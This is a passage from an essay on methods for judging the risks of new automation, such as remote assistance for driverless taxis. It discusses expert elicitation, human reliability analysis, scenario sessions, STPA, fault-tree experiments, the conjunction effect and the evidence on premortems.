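*IDEA* stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make second private estimates, which the organisers average. The experts don't have to agree, and the organisers can add seed questions and weights.

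Discussion should help when different people know different things. A fleet controller may know how calls bunch together, and a software engineer may know what triggers a car's request for help. Discussion helps less when everyone makes the same mistake. In METR's first trial, every group got the direction wrong, and discussing their forecasts or taking the average or median would probably not have corrected it.

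### Seed questions come from systems that already exist

The main difficulty in testing experts on new automation is that seed questions need known answers, which come from systems that someone has already run. A controller who scores 0.68 on questions about bus control rooms has shown good judgment about control rooms, but not about the driverless taxis that the city is asking about.

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how closely they resemble the real questions. The best concern future events in the same field whose outcomes will be known shortly after the exercise. Questions about past events in a neighbouring field are a last resort. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. The organisers had no data on that pairing, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.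 A new automation regime is often a similar case, because the streets and software are familiar but the division of work between them is new. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields.

Whether a good score carries over to the new system probably depends on how the expert earned it. Some experts do well because they know the old system's numbers, and that knowledge may be useless or misleading in the new one. Others do well because they notice how little they know and widen their ranges, which would be valuable anywhere. We can't tell the two apart from the calibration score. Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition gives some reason for pessimism, since experts often feel just as sure outside the area they know.

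The kind of question matters as well as the subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco power cut was a problem of dependence, so seed questions about the average number of requests per day could have given the most weight to experts who were worse at judging it.

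An organisation could make the test more relevant by drawing its seed questions from earlier changes. For example, it could ask experts who have not seen the figures how many calls the control room took in the first month after it introduced automatic dispatch, and how many the operators answered late. A good score would be evidence that the expert can judge a system just after it changes. The published comparisons of weighting methods provide little evidence of this skill, because they do not separate questions about newly changed systems from the rest.

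### Predicting what nuclear crews will do

Analysts in the nuclear industry do something close to judging a new regime when they estimate how often operators will fail in rare emergencies. In *human reliability analysis*, they assign a probability of failure to each action that a plant needs from its crew, such as isolating a leaking steam generator. They derive each probability from the procedures, displays, training and time available, using one of many methods. Regulators use these probabilities when they assess a plant's risk.

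The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a large test of these methods, which it describes in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Organisations from ten countries took part. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a full-scope control room simulator in Halden, Norway. In some, a steam generator tube ruptured, and in others the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. Teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without knowing the results, and the study assessed 14 applications of the methods. By the NRC's count, it compared predictions with performance for nine actions in the tube ruptures and four in the losses of feedwater.

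*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that earlier studies had mostly compared one method's predictions with another's, which can show that analysts disagree but not who is right. The Halden study also compared the reasons analysts gave for a likely failure with what the crews had found difficult, so a team of analysts could be right about the cause but wrong about the probability.

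The analysts' probability estimates were not very accurate. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, they underestimated failures in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another. Predictions and results were spread over a factor of nearly a thousand. For a control centre that handles 1,000 requests a day, two estimates that differ by only a factor of 100 could predict one mishandled request a day or 100.

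Some of the apparent error may come from the small number of crews. If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. The simulator runs could therefore show that an analyst had badly underestimated how often crews fail at a difficult action, but could hardly check a prediction of one failure in 10,000 attempts.

Analysts can disagree because they use different methods or because they apply the same method differently. The NRC and its partners ran a second study at an American plant's simulator. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) reports both studies, which together include comparisons between teams that used the same method. The results depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience. *Model, Method, and Data Issues* attributes this to unclear guidance, which left analysts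 to fill the gaps in their own ways.

These analysts had considerable advantages over someone judging an unbuilt system. The reactors were of a familiar type, the crews had licences and written procedures, and the researchers specified the accidents in advance. An organisation that asks for the probability that a remote operator will miss an urgent request should probably expect at least as much disagreement. It would do well to get independent estimates from several analysts, because a single estimate would not show how much they disagree.

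### What do risk scores for autonomous ships rest on?

Experts have also produced numerical estimates for ships that sail with few or no people aboard. *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation* compares manual, remote and autonomous control. Experts developed rules of thumb for three generic accident scenarios. The framework covers failures of people, organisations, the ship, its environment and its technology.

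The framework expresses risk as a *risk priority number*. This is usually the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect. The ship framework uses ranges instead of single numbers to allow for uncertainty. If experts score a failure of the link to shore at 7 to 9 for severity, 2 to 5 for frequency and 3 to 6 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number lies between 42 and 270.

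Such a range is less misleading than a single number, but it still records only what the experts think. It does not mean the same as a 90% range in Cooke's model, because the scores are not quantities that anyone could later measure. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a severity of 8 is exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4, which nobody has established.

The evidence behind the experts' opinions is thin too. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions* (2024) reports that earlier studies used records from crewed ships, a mixture of those records and data from trials of autonomous ships, and scores from structured interviews with experts. It questions whether failure records from crewed ships and experimental data belong in the same analysis. The experts' scores may not be independent of the crewed-ship records, since most people who know ships well learned about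 them on crewed ones. When experts score frequency, they may be starting from the failure rate of crewed ships and guessing how much to change it.

The framework is more useful as a list of failures that can happen under remote control but not manual control. A ship's officer can say a lot about what a person ashore would fail to hear, feel or see, and a designer can act on that without a numerical estimate.

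Where an organisation does need a number, it can ask experts to estimate only the part that its records don't supply. The operators of *Autosub3*, a robot submarine with a recorded history of faults, wanted to know the risk of losing it under ice. *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss* gave experts that history and asked how likely each fault would be to cause the submarine's loss in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. A fault that forces the submarine to the surface is a nuisance in open water but may be fatal under a thick ice shelf. The record showed how often faults occurred, so the experts had to judge only their consequences in the new setting.

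A robotaxi company could do the same with its log of requests for help, by asking experienced controllers, for each type of request, what would happen if 200 cars sent it at once. The method would still miss any fault that appears only in the new setting, because the log has no entry for it.

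## What do future scenarios draw out of experienced operators?

An experienced controller placed in a situation that produces a fault may recognise it even if no log has recorded it. *Scenario elicitation* relies on this by presenting practitioners with concrete future situations and recording what they say they would do and what they expect to go wrong.

People imagine the future largely from memory. *Unravelling future thinking* (Colin, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews the psychology of how they do this. People recombine remembered events and general knowledge, picture distant events more vaguely, and have trouble picturing objects that do not exist yet. Asking a controller a general question about a new system, such as "would this work?", is quicker than presenting a scenario, but the controller will probably picture today's control room with one thing changed and answer honestly about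 that. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites a similar habit among people who lived on flood plains, who tended to treat the largest flood they had recently seen as the worst one worth preparing for.

When the organisers present a specific situation, they choose what the practitioner has to picture. The practitioner also has to use the new rules instead of just approving of them.

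### Air traffic control by exception

In the mid-1990s, American aviation planners proposed a system called *free flight*. Pilots would choose their own routes and take over much of the responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in when crews could not resolve a conflict themselves or when the airspace became too busy, rather than direct every flight. This resembles on-the-loop control, except that the controller supervises flight crews as well as machines.

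The planners expected more traffic, less routine work and perhaps fewer controllers. The proposal relied on an old principle, *management by exception*. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor advised that managers should see only summaries in which an assistant had marked anything unusually good or bad.

Dekker and Woods wanted to know what this job would be like for a controller. As part of a NASA-funded project, they invited four working air traffic controllers averaging almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. The participants first studied the proposed rules, printed as fake pages from future controllers' handbooks and official circulars. Then they gathered around a still picture of a future radar screen and took over the traffic as they would at a change of shift.

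Two streams of aircraft were about to cross when one aircraft's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, began sending the code for a radio failure. The crew had just reported starting to climb, and the aircraft's altitude reports had stopped too, so nobody knew how high it was. The crew might continue to the aircraft's home base, because the airline had its own mechanics there, or land at the nearest suitable airport.

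The participants first tried to work out what the silent aircraft would do. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could be at 37,000 by now. One controller was sure that the crew would go to the nearest airport. Another expected them to fly to the start of their approach and circle until their scheduled arrival time, but the pilot did not believe they would. Someone suggested that the airline's dispatchers might be able to tell from the engine settings whether the aircraft was climbing, but others objected to the amount of coordination this would take.

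They then considered what to do about the rest of the traffic:

- One controller proposed taking control of every incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. The others said that suddenly taking on a whole rush hour would be "a mad scramble", and that the spacing might be twice what was needed.
- They could leave the crews free but have them announce each manoeuvre first. One controller said that anyone dealing with the emergency would be too busy to listen.
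- They could take control of only the aircraft at the front. But nobody would know what the ones behind were going to do, and mixing controlled and free aircraft might bring them together.
- They could just warn everyone about the silent aircraft, but they could not say where it was going.

One controller asked whether they had to do anything at all. Another thought the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays. Those displays depend partly on the other aircraft's altitude reports, which had stopped.

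### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take away from each. The controllers did not agree on any of these decisions, because each one limited the others.

Controllers deciding when to step in face what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. If they step in early, they do not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to control many. This is a lot of work, slows the traffic, and is hard to justify to pilots who cannot see anything wrong. If they wait until they know which aircraft are in danger, they have time to instruct only a few, those few need detailed instructions, and controlled and free aircraft end up in the same airspace. By then, there may be little the controllers can usefully do.

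They think an alarm would not solve the problem, because someone would have to set its threshold. An alarm with a low threshold would go off before there was a clear reason to act, while a high threshold would leave the controller to take over the traffic when the situation was already bad. They would rather the machine kept the controller informed about how hard it is working to keep things normal, so that the controller can look into a difficulty before it becomes an emergency.

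Experience might not solve this problem either. A controller who steps in late and has a scare will probably step in earlier next time. But a controller who steps in early can't see whether it was necessary, and so may gradually return to waiting.

The session involved one group of six people working on one incident, which the researchers had designed to be hard. The group had no time limit and the traffic did not move, so the session could not show how quickly a controller would become overloaded. Dekker and Woods say that neither training nor experience can remove the dilemma, but a group's first attempt at new rules is weak evidence for that, because controllers might in time settle on conventions that make the choice easier. The researchers did find the same three linked decisions in other incidents, including thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, so the dilemma was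 not limited to radio failures.

The study also didn't include a second group that was simply asked whether free flight would work, so it doesn't measure how much the scenario added. Still, the plain question seems unlikely to have produced four possible responses and a practical objection to each. The sessions also produced a design idea. In one situation, the controllers found it easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to tell each one where to go, so the new system would need a way to announce that a piece of airspace was closed.

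### How to build a future incident

The method needs little equipment. An organisation that wanted to know how remote operators would cope with a much larger fleet of driverless taxis could follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose an event that could happen with any technology. Dekker and Woods used equipment failures and bad weather, and a taxi company could use a power cut or a flooded underpass.
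2. Ask people from several jobs where the new arrangement looks weak, and build the incident around their answers. These people should not take part in the session, because they already know the problem.
3. Write the new rules in the form in which staff normally receive rules, and give people time to learn them.
4. Build as much of the future workplace as the problem requires. A map and some printed screens may be enough.
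5. Add facts that leave the right response unclear. For example, a car might report that its path is blocked while its camera shows an empty road.
6. Begin with an ordinary handover, introduce the event, and have the participants solve it together under the new rules.
7. Record the options they reject and their reasons, as well as any information they look for and cannot find.

The fifth step probably takes the most skill. If the aircraft had been flying level towards the nearest airport when its radio failed, the controllers could have guessed what it would do, and the session would mainly have tested whether they had read the rules. The sixth step is hard because people go back to familiar habits. When one participant asked for the silent aircraft's last reported altitude, another had to check the new rules and point out that the altitude no longer counted.

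Dekker and Woods argue that realistic problems and participants with real expertise matter more at this stage than realistic equipment, so even a paper map can reveal something about a future control room. They also chose not to wait for a more complete design, because a system becomes harder to change as it develops.

### What will still be true in the new system?

The organisers of such a session have to decide which parts of today's work to carry over into the scenario. *Cognitive work analysis* is a systematic way to do this. Analysts describe the purposes and limits that shape a job rather than the steps people currently follow, because those steps depend on today's tools.

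Miller and Feigh used it to study spacewalks. Astronauts on a spacewalk near Earth rely on a large team of flight controllers on the ground, and by July 2016 about 28% of spacewalks had run into a significant problem that required the team's immediate help. On Mars, the signal delay will rule out immediate help from Earth, so someone on the mission will have to do at least part of the flight controllers' job.

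To find out what that job consists of, the researchers interviewed flight controllers and studied recordings of spacewalks from the International Space Station, the Space Shuttle and the Apollo programme. They arranged what they learned in levels, from the purpose of a spacewalk down to the hardware. The upper levels should stay the same when the hardware changes. Two functions, keeping to the timeline and managing life support, mattered throughout every spacewalk.

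For each function, the researchers then listed the questions controllers need answered at each point, leaving out how controllers currently find the answers. An astronaut on Mars will need the same answer that a controller today might get from a colleague at the next desk, but will have to get it another way. The researchers turned the questions into requirements for a support tool and observed NASA's practice missions on Earth to see how the work might be organised. Finally, they built a small simulation in which people did the job with either paper aids or new software.

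The method's weakness is that it starts from existing work. It could show that someone must watch the oxygen supply, but would be less likely to reveal a task that only the new arrangement creates, such as deciding whether to act before a reply from Earth arrives. It is also slow. Understanding the present work took most of two years, and the whole project took four. An organisation with less time could do a shorter version, then use future incidents to see what happens when one person must attend to the important functions at the same time.

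### Searching a design instead of a memory

Both methods depend on practitioners thinking of the right things. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, depends less on their memory because analysts search the system's design. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, the commands each controller can give, and the information it gets back.

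The analysts go through the commands one at a time and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe. In free flight, one command would be a controller's decision to take an aircraft back under control:

- The controller does not take control, although two aircraft are converging and neither crew is reacting.
- The controller takes control when doing so creates a danger, for example by turning one aircraft towards another that is still choosing its own route.
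- The controller takes control too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller gives control back too soon or keeps it too long.

For each dangerous case, the analysts work out how it could happen. The controller's screen might show an outdated altitude, or a crew might not have heard the instruction.

The practitioners showed how acting too early and acting too late were connected, through workload and the need to justify an intervention. Analysts could have identified both problems without any controllers present, because both are on STPA's standard list, but they might well have treated them separately. The obvious remedy for late action is an earlier alarm, which makes the problem of acting too early worse. The practitioners never took control of any aircraft, so they had no occasion to discuss giving it back too soon. An STPA analyst would have reached that possibility by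 continuing down the list.

The two methods therefore work well together. An organisation could use STPA to find dangerous cases and turn the most puzzling ones into future-incident scenarios for its operators to work through. But STPA depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave the airline's dispatchers out of it, they will not examine the dispatchers' instructions, and the finished analysis will still look complete.

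### Do experts notice what is missing?

A well-known experiment tested whether people notice such gaps. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes, and then their causes. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* introduced the technique to managers and engineers as a way to make new aircraft designs safer. Analysts can also assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities to estimate the risk of failure for the whole system. They have done this for nuclear plants and other technologies whose records are too short to estimate risk by counting accidents.

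Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the experiment in 1978 and retell it in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

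Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the number for that category should have risen a great deal. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had noticed | "Other" in the shortened tree |
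|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Each expected number is the missing branches' share in the full tree plus the share originally under "other". For the mechanics, for example, the starting system accounted for 10.8 failures in 100, ignition for 24.8, mischief for 2.5 and the original "other" for 6.0, which makes 44.1.

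Slovic and colleagues say that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. Their figures can be read slightly more favorably, since the mechanics made about 40% of the necessary adjustment, while the students who saw the same shortened tree made about 16%. There were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference could be partly luck. But in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. Expertise seems to help people notice gaps, but much less than one would hope, given that the mechanics' diagram left out the ignition system.

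Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people left "other" so low. The missing causes may not have come to mind, people may have been unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or they may have trusted the diagram because a researcher had given it to them, which would be sensible. All three could also affect operators who receive an official list of hazards from their employer, so the employer would be wrong to take a small number beside "other" as evidence that the list is nearly complete. It would be better to have the operators write their own lists before they see the official one.

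In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list of hazards can therefore make the whole system look safer. A set of scenarios is also an incomplete list, so if a company's operators handle eight future incidents well, everyone may become more confident than eight incidents can justify.

Some gaps are hard to see because they involve several branches at once. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but the builders had not separated the systems' control cables, and a single fire damaged all five. An analyst who considered each system separately could have judged every one correctly and still badly underestimated the chance of losing them together.

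### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Scenarios cause a second problem when people use them to estimate probabilities. Practitioners need detail to respond to a scenario, but each added detail makes the scenario less probable, because one more thing has to happen. People often feel that the added detail makes it more probable.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension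 and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made the same mistake about disasters. On average, they put the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America the following year at 2.2%, and the probability of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone is called the *conjunction effect*.

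Each forecaster saw only one of the two descriptions, so, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nothing would have led them to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen, and that the higher first number pulls up their estimate of the second. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a major power cut next year, and a power cut would have a 60% chance of causing a backlog of requests from driverless taxis. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, so the chance of a backlog from any cause is at least 6%. Someone who has just worked through the power cut in detail is thinking mainly about the 60%, and may say 20% for the whole scenario. Someone asked only about backlogs may not think of power cuts, and may say 3%.

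Scenarios can also make a plan look too safe. Suppose opening a remote assistance centre depends on ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going well. The chance that all ten go well is only about 60% (0.95^10), but a scenario in which they do sounds convincing because each step is likely. The other 40% is spread across many different failures, none of which would make a very convincing story.

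The error becomes much less common when people think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. An organisation could therefore ask how many of the next 100 power cuts would lead to a backlog. This should make the answers more consistent with one another, but it can't make up for the fact that nobody has operated the automation yet.

### Keeping scenarios away from the numbers

A vivid scenario tends to raise people's estimate for the failure it describes, while an incomplete set of scenarios tends to lower their estimate for the failures it leaves out. An organisation therefore could not correct for both effects by adjusting every estimate downwards. Nobody knows how large either effect would be in a particular control room.

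Discussing a remote risk can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading genetic researchers in the 1970s publicly raised some remote risks of their work, and the public debate soon treated those hypothetical dangers as if they were real. Colin and colleagues note that people can even mistake a vividly imagined event for one that happened. An organisation that wants frequency estimates from its operators should probably collect them before the scenario session, or from people who did not take part.

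Even so, the failures found in a scenario remain real possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman themselves consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome could happen. The designers of free flight could act on the controllers' dilemma without knowing how often radios fail. Likewise, a team that runs a premortem, imagining that its own plan has already failed, could act on the failures it finds without knowing how likely they are.

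Aviation authorities can already count how often aircraft lose their radios, and free flight would not obviously change that rate. But they could not look up how often controllers under free flight would step in too late after a radio failure. To estimate that, researchers would need many controllers, moving traffic and a way to time their responses, which is closer to how they tested the same air traffic proposals in simulators.

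## Do premortems find real risks?

In a future-incident session, the organisers choose what goes wrong. In a *premortem*, the participants do: a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, devised the exercise. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
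2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

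In an earlier version of the premortem, from Klein's 2003 book, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete disaster, but not its cause. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* adapts this version for forecasters. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Introduction to research* (2019) includes two later steps from the same book. The team deals with its three greatest concerns first, then regularly rereads the list of concerns to notice early signs of trouble.

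People often notice a flaw in a plan and keep quiet, and a premortem is meant to get them to speak up. McDermott (2023) describes a class at which Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. In one of Klein's cases, a team was planning software for military air campaigns. One member sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, then pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

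In a premortem, the leader starts by declaring that the plan has failed, so people with doubts can help by explaining why. They would otherwise have to argue that the plan might fail, which can look disloyal in an ordinary meeting.

A premortem can help a team name problems because the team treats the failure as certain, which psychologists call *prospective hindsight*. The team members then only have to explain the failure, whereas people asked what might go wrong tend to judge whether each problem is likely enough to mention.

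### A premortem on remote assistance

Suppose a robotaxi company plans to have each remote operator answer requests from forty cars. Its team includes a controller from a bus company, a former taxi driver, a software engineer and the designer of the operators' screen. The leader asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the city has shut the service down after one terrible evening.

| Reason for the failure | Who could supply it |
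|---|---|
| The shift changed in the middle of the trouble, and nobody passed on a request that was still open. | Controller, from experience |
| Tired operators approved manoeuvres without looking properly at the pictures. | Controller, from experience |
| An operator sent a car around a stopped van as passengers were stepping out in front of it. | Driver, from experience |
| Cars that waited more than a minute sent their requests again, and the copies filled the queue. | Software engineer |
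| Pictures arrived several seconds late, and the screen did not show the delay. | Designer |
| The screen listed requests in order of arrival, so a car on a railway crossing waited behind nine cars at the kerb. | Controller and designer together |

The first three reasons come from work that people already do. The next two depend on how the software and the screen work, so driving experience wouldn't suggest them. The last one requires both a controller, who knows that some calls can't wait, and a designer, who knows that the screen has no way to move them up. A company that invited only drivers and controllers would get a sensible list with a large gap, and people are poor at noticing such gaps.

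Some of these failures would make others worse. Repeated requests lengthen the queue, and operators facing a long queue are more likely to approve requests without looking at them. A round of one-line answers can easily miss this, so the leader should probably ask which failures would cause or worsen others.

In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe a premortem their team ran on a rather similar service. They were designing a system to connect people with little computer experience to human tutors by video, using borrowed tablets. The team's software developers and human factors researchers had seemed to be considering separate sets of risks. In about an hour and a half, six people listed 17 ways a tutoring session could fail and 13 ways lending the tablets could fail. The list included too many users in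 the queue and no tutors logging on. Of the 33 solutions they proposed, 15 were new to everyone on the team.

A team can therefore use a premortem to think of specific, believable failures in a system that does not exist yet. Bettin and colleagues did not compare their list with what later went wrong. They warn that a premortem isn't guaranteed to find every risk and that, when hazards are high, it can complement more deliberate methods but not replace them.

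Military planners report good experiences too. An article for the Atlantic Council describes a team that reviewed a couple of dozen strategies and concepts for the Pentagon between 2002 and 2007 and learned something new from every premortem. This is encouraging, but a team could learn something new by considering a risk that never materialises.

### How "more reasons" became "correct reasons"

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein's article describes the finding as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future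 outcomes".

A team can list more reasons for failure without finding more real problems. Suppose it would normally list ten reasons, four of which would turn out to be real problems, but lists 13 with prospective hindsight. If the three extra reasons are all fanciful, the team has still found only four real problems, and a smaller share of its list is right.

The stronger claim has spread anyway. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, describes the 1989 result as a 30% gain in accuracy.

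Later studies did look at quality. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions*, had auditors think of ways a client might have committed fraud. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that the experiment involved 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, and that a premortem produced more and better ideas than brainstorming. Auditors know a lot about fraud, so this is useful evidence that the method works with experienced people, though a good idea about possible fraud may not match any fraud that was committed.

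It is less clear that a premortem produces more reasons than other ways of thinking about failure. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with imagining the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In a second experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. The methods led people to different kinds of reason in both experiments, so an organisation might benefit from using both.

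The largest field record comes from Savannah River, a US nuclear site. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of Energy Department contractors, covers 39 premortems that identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Project teams later reviewed each project more systematically, one activity at a time. Of 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) had come from premortems.

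This comparison favours the premortem, because it came first and was credited with any risk that both methods would have found. The risks that only the later reviews found were about as serious, on average, as those from the premortems, so the premortems missed more than trivial risks. The 74% covers only risks that somebody predicted. If another 100 serious problems had appeared during the work without anyone predicting them, the premortems' share would have been 60%. EFCOG did not check the registers against what happened.

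### The torpedo experiment

One experiment did use real events as part of its scoring. In 2016 David Gallop and colleagues asked 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to assess a plan to upgrade a torpedo. The existing torpedo exploded on impact, and the upgrade would add a fuse to set it off near its target. The researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

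A panel of senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. To count as a "quality" risk, an idea had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The panel also checked which ideas matched the damaging surprises in the historical project the researchers had based the scenario on.

Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that premortem teams did better in three of its hypothesis tests. They found more quality risks, proposed better changes and were more likely to identify the historical surprises.

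The match with the historical surprises is the closest thing in this research to a test of accuracy. The quality scores are weaker evidence, because a risk can be creative and plausible without being real, and a dull risk may still occur. The experiment was also smaller than the number of participants makes it look, because they worked in teams of four to six. There were between 17 and 25 teams, about ten for each method, all working on the same case.

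The researchers also chose a project in which something had gone badly wrong, which suits an exercise that assumes failure. They would have had to include projects that went smoothly to learn how often a premortem raises needless alarm. The upgrade also changed a familiar weapon, whereas a new automation regime may change who makes the decisions.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

The best-supported effect of a premortem is lower confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students judge a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

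Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott later repeated the basic result in *Premortem*, using a university's plan for handling a security breach. They had each of 53 students imagine that the plan had failed, imagine that it had succeeded, or do an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence in the plan than either of the other groups. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference. The drop in confidence may therefore come mostly from imagining the failure rather than from hearing colleagues' doubts, though the experiment was too small to be sure.

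None of these experiments could show whether the new level of confidence was closer to the truth, because nobody carried out the plans and recorded how often they worked. Suppose a team gives its plan a 90% chance of success before a premortem and 70% afterwards:

- If 60% of such plans succeed, the team's expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25.
- If 95% succeed, it worsens from 0.05 to 0.11.

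People promoting a new system are often overconfident, so a premortem will probably help them. Operators who dislike the change may be too pessimistic. The drone operators had already underestimated how many aircraft they could supervise, so asking them to imagine failure would hardly have helped.

An organisation that only wants to reduce overconfidence may have quicker options than a premortem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. A premortem also produces a list of possible failures, which is probably the better reason to hold one.

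### Do teams act on what they find?

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested what else the exercise does to people's thinking. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or tried to solve anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and explained why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

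Imagining a bad result lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. It also led people to give more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The researchers then let participants try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, and found no difference between the groups in how many did so.

Luck affects basketball results, so some of those explanations may have been correct. The participants were also explaining their own imagined failures, not those of a team's plan. But a team at a robotaxi company could easily fall into the same habit, blaming a power cut, a careless cyclist and a hostile city council while leaving out the company's decision to give each operator forty cars. After the first round, the leader could ask everyone to name one company decision that contributed to the failure.

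A team may find faults in its plan during a premortem and still not change it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with a total of 68 members, that were each spending a year making a video game. On average, a team found about 18 reasons for failure and 17 remedies. Many of the reasons involved too much complexity, such as too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games.

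Other groups have acted on what their premortems found. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which 48 military cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams planned better, made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and they took no longer overall. Dickinson also describes a study of 187 undergraduates in which teams that held a premortem took steps to improve their results during the term.

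The cadets' results are the best evidence that a premortem can improve what people do as well as what they write down. The cadets could change their plans immediately, with almost no effort or expense, and soon saw the result. A company that has already hired its operators and promised an opening date would find it much harder to act on an objection to assigning each operator forty cars.

Some of the improvement may also come from thinking about the task beforehand, whether or not anyone assumes failure. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, studied 119 teams of three who had to solve as many puzzles as possible. Some teams first discussed the result they wanted, what might help or hinder them, and what they would do. The researchers concluded that this discussion, which focuses on success, is also a promising way to improve performance.

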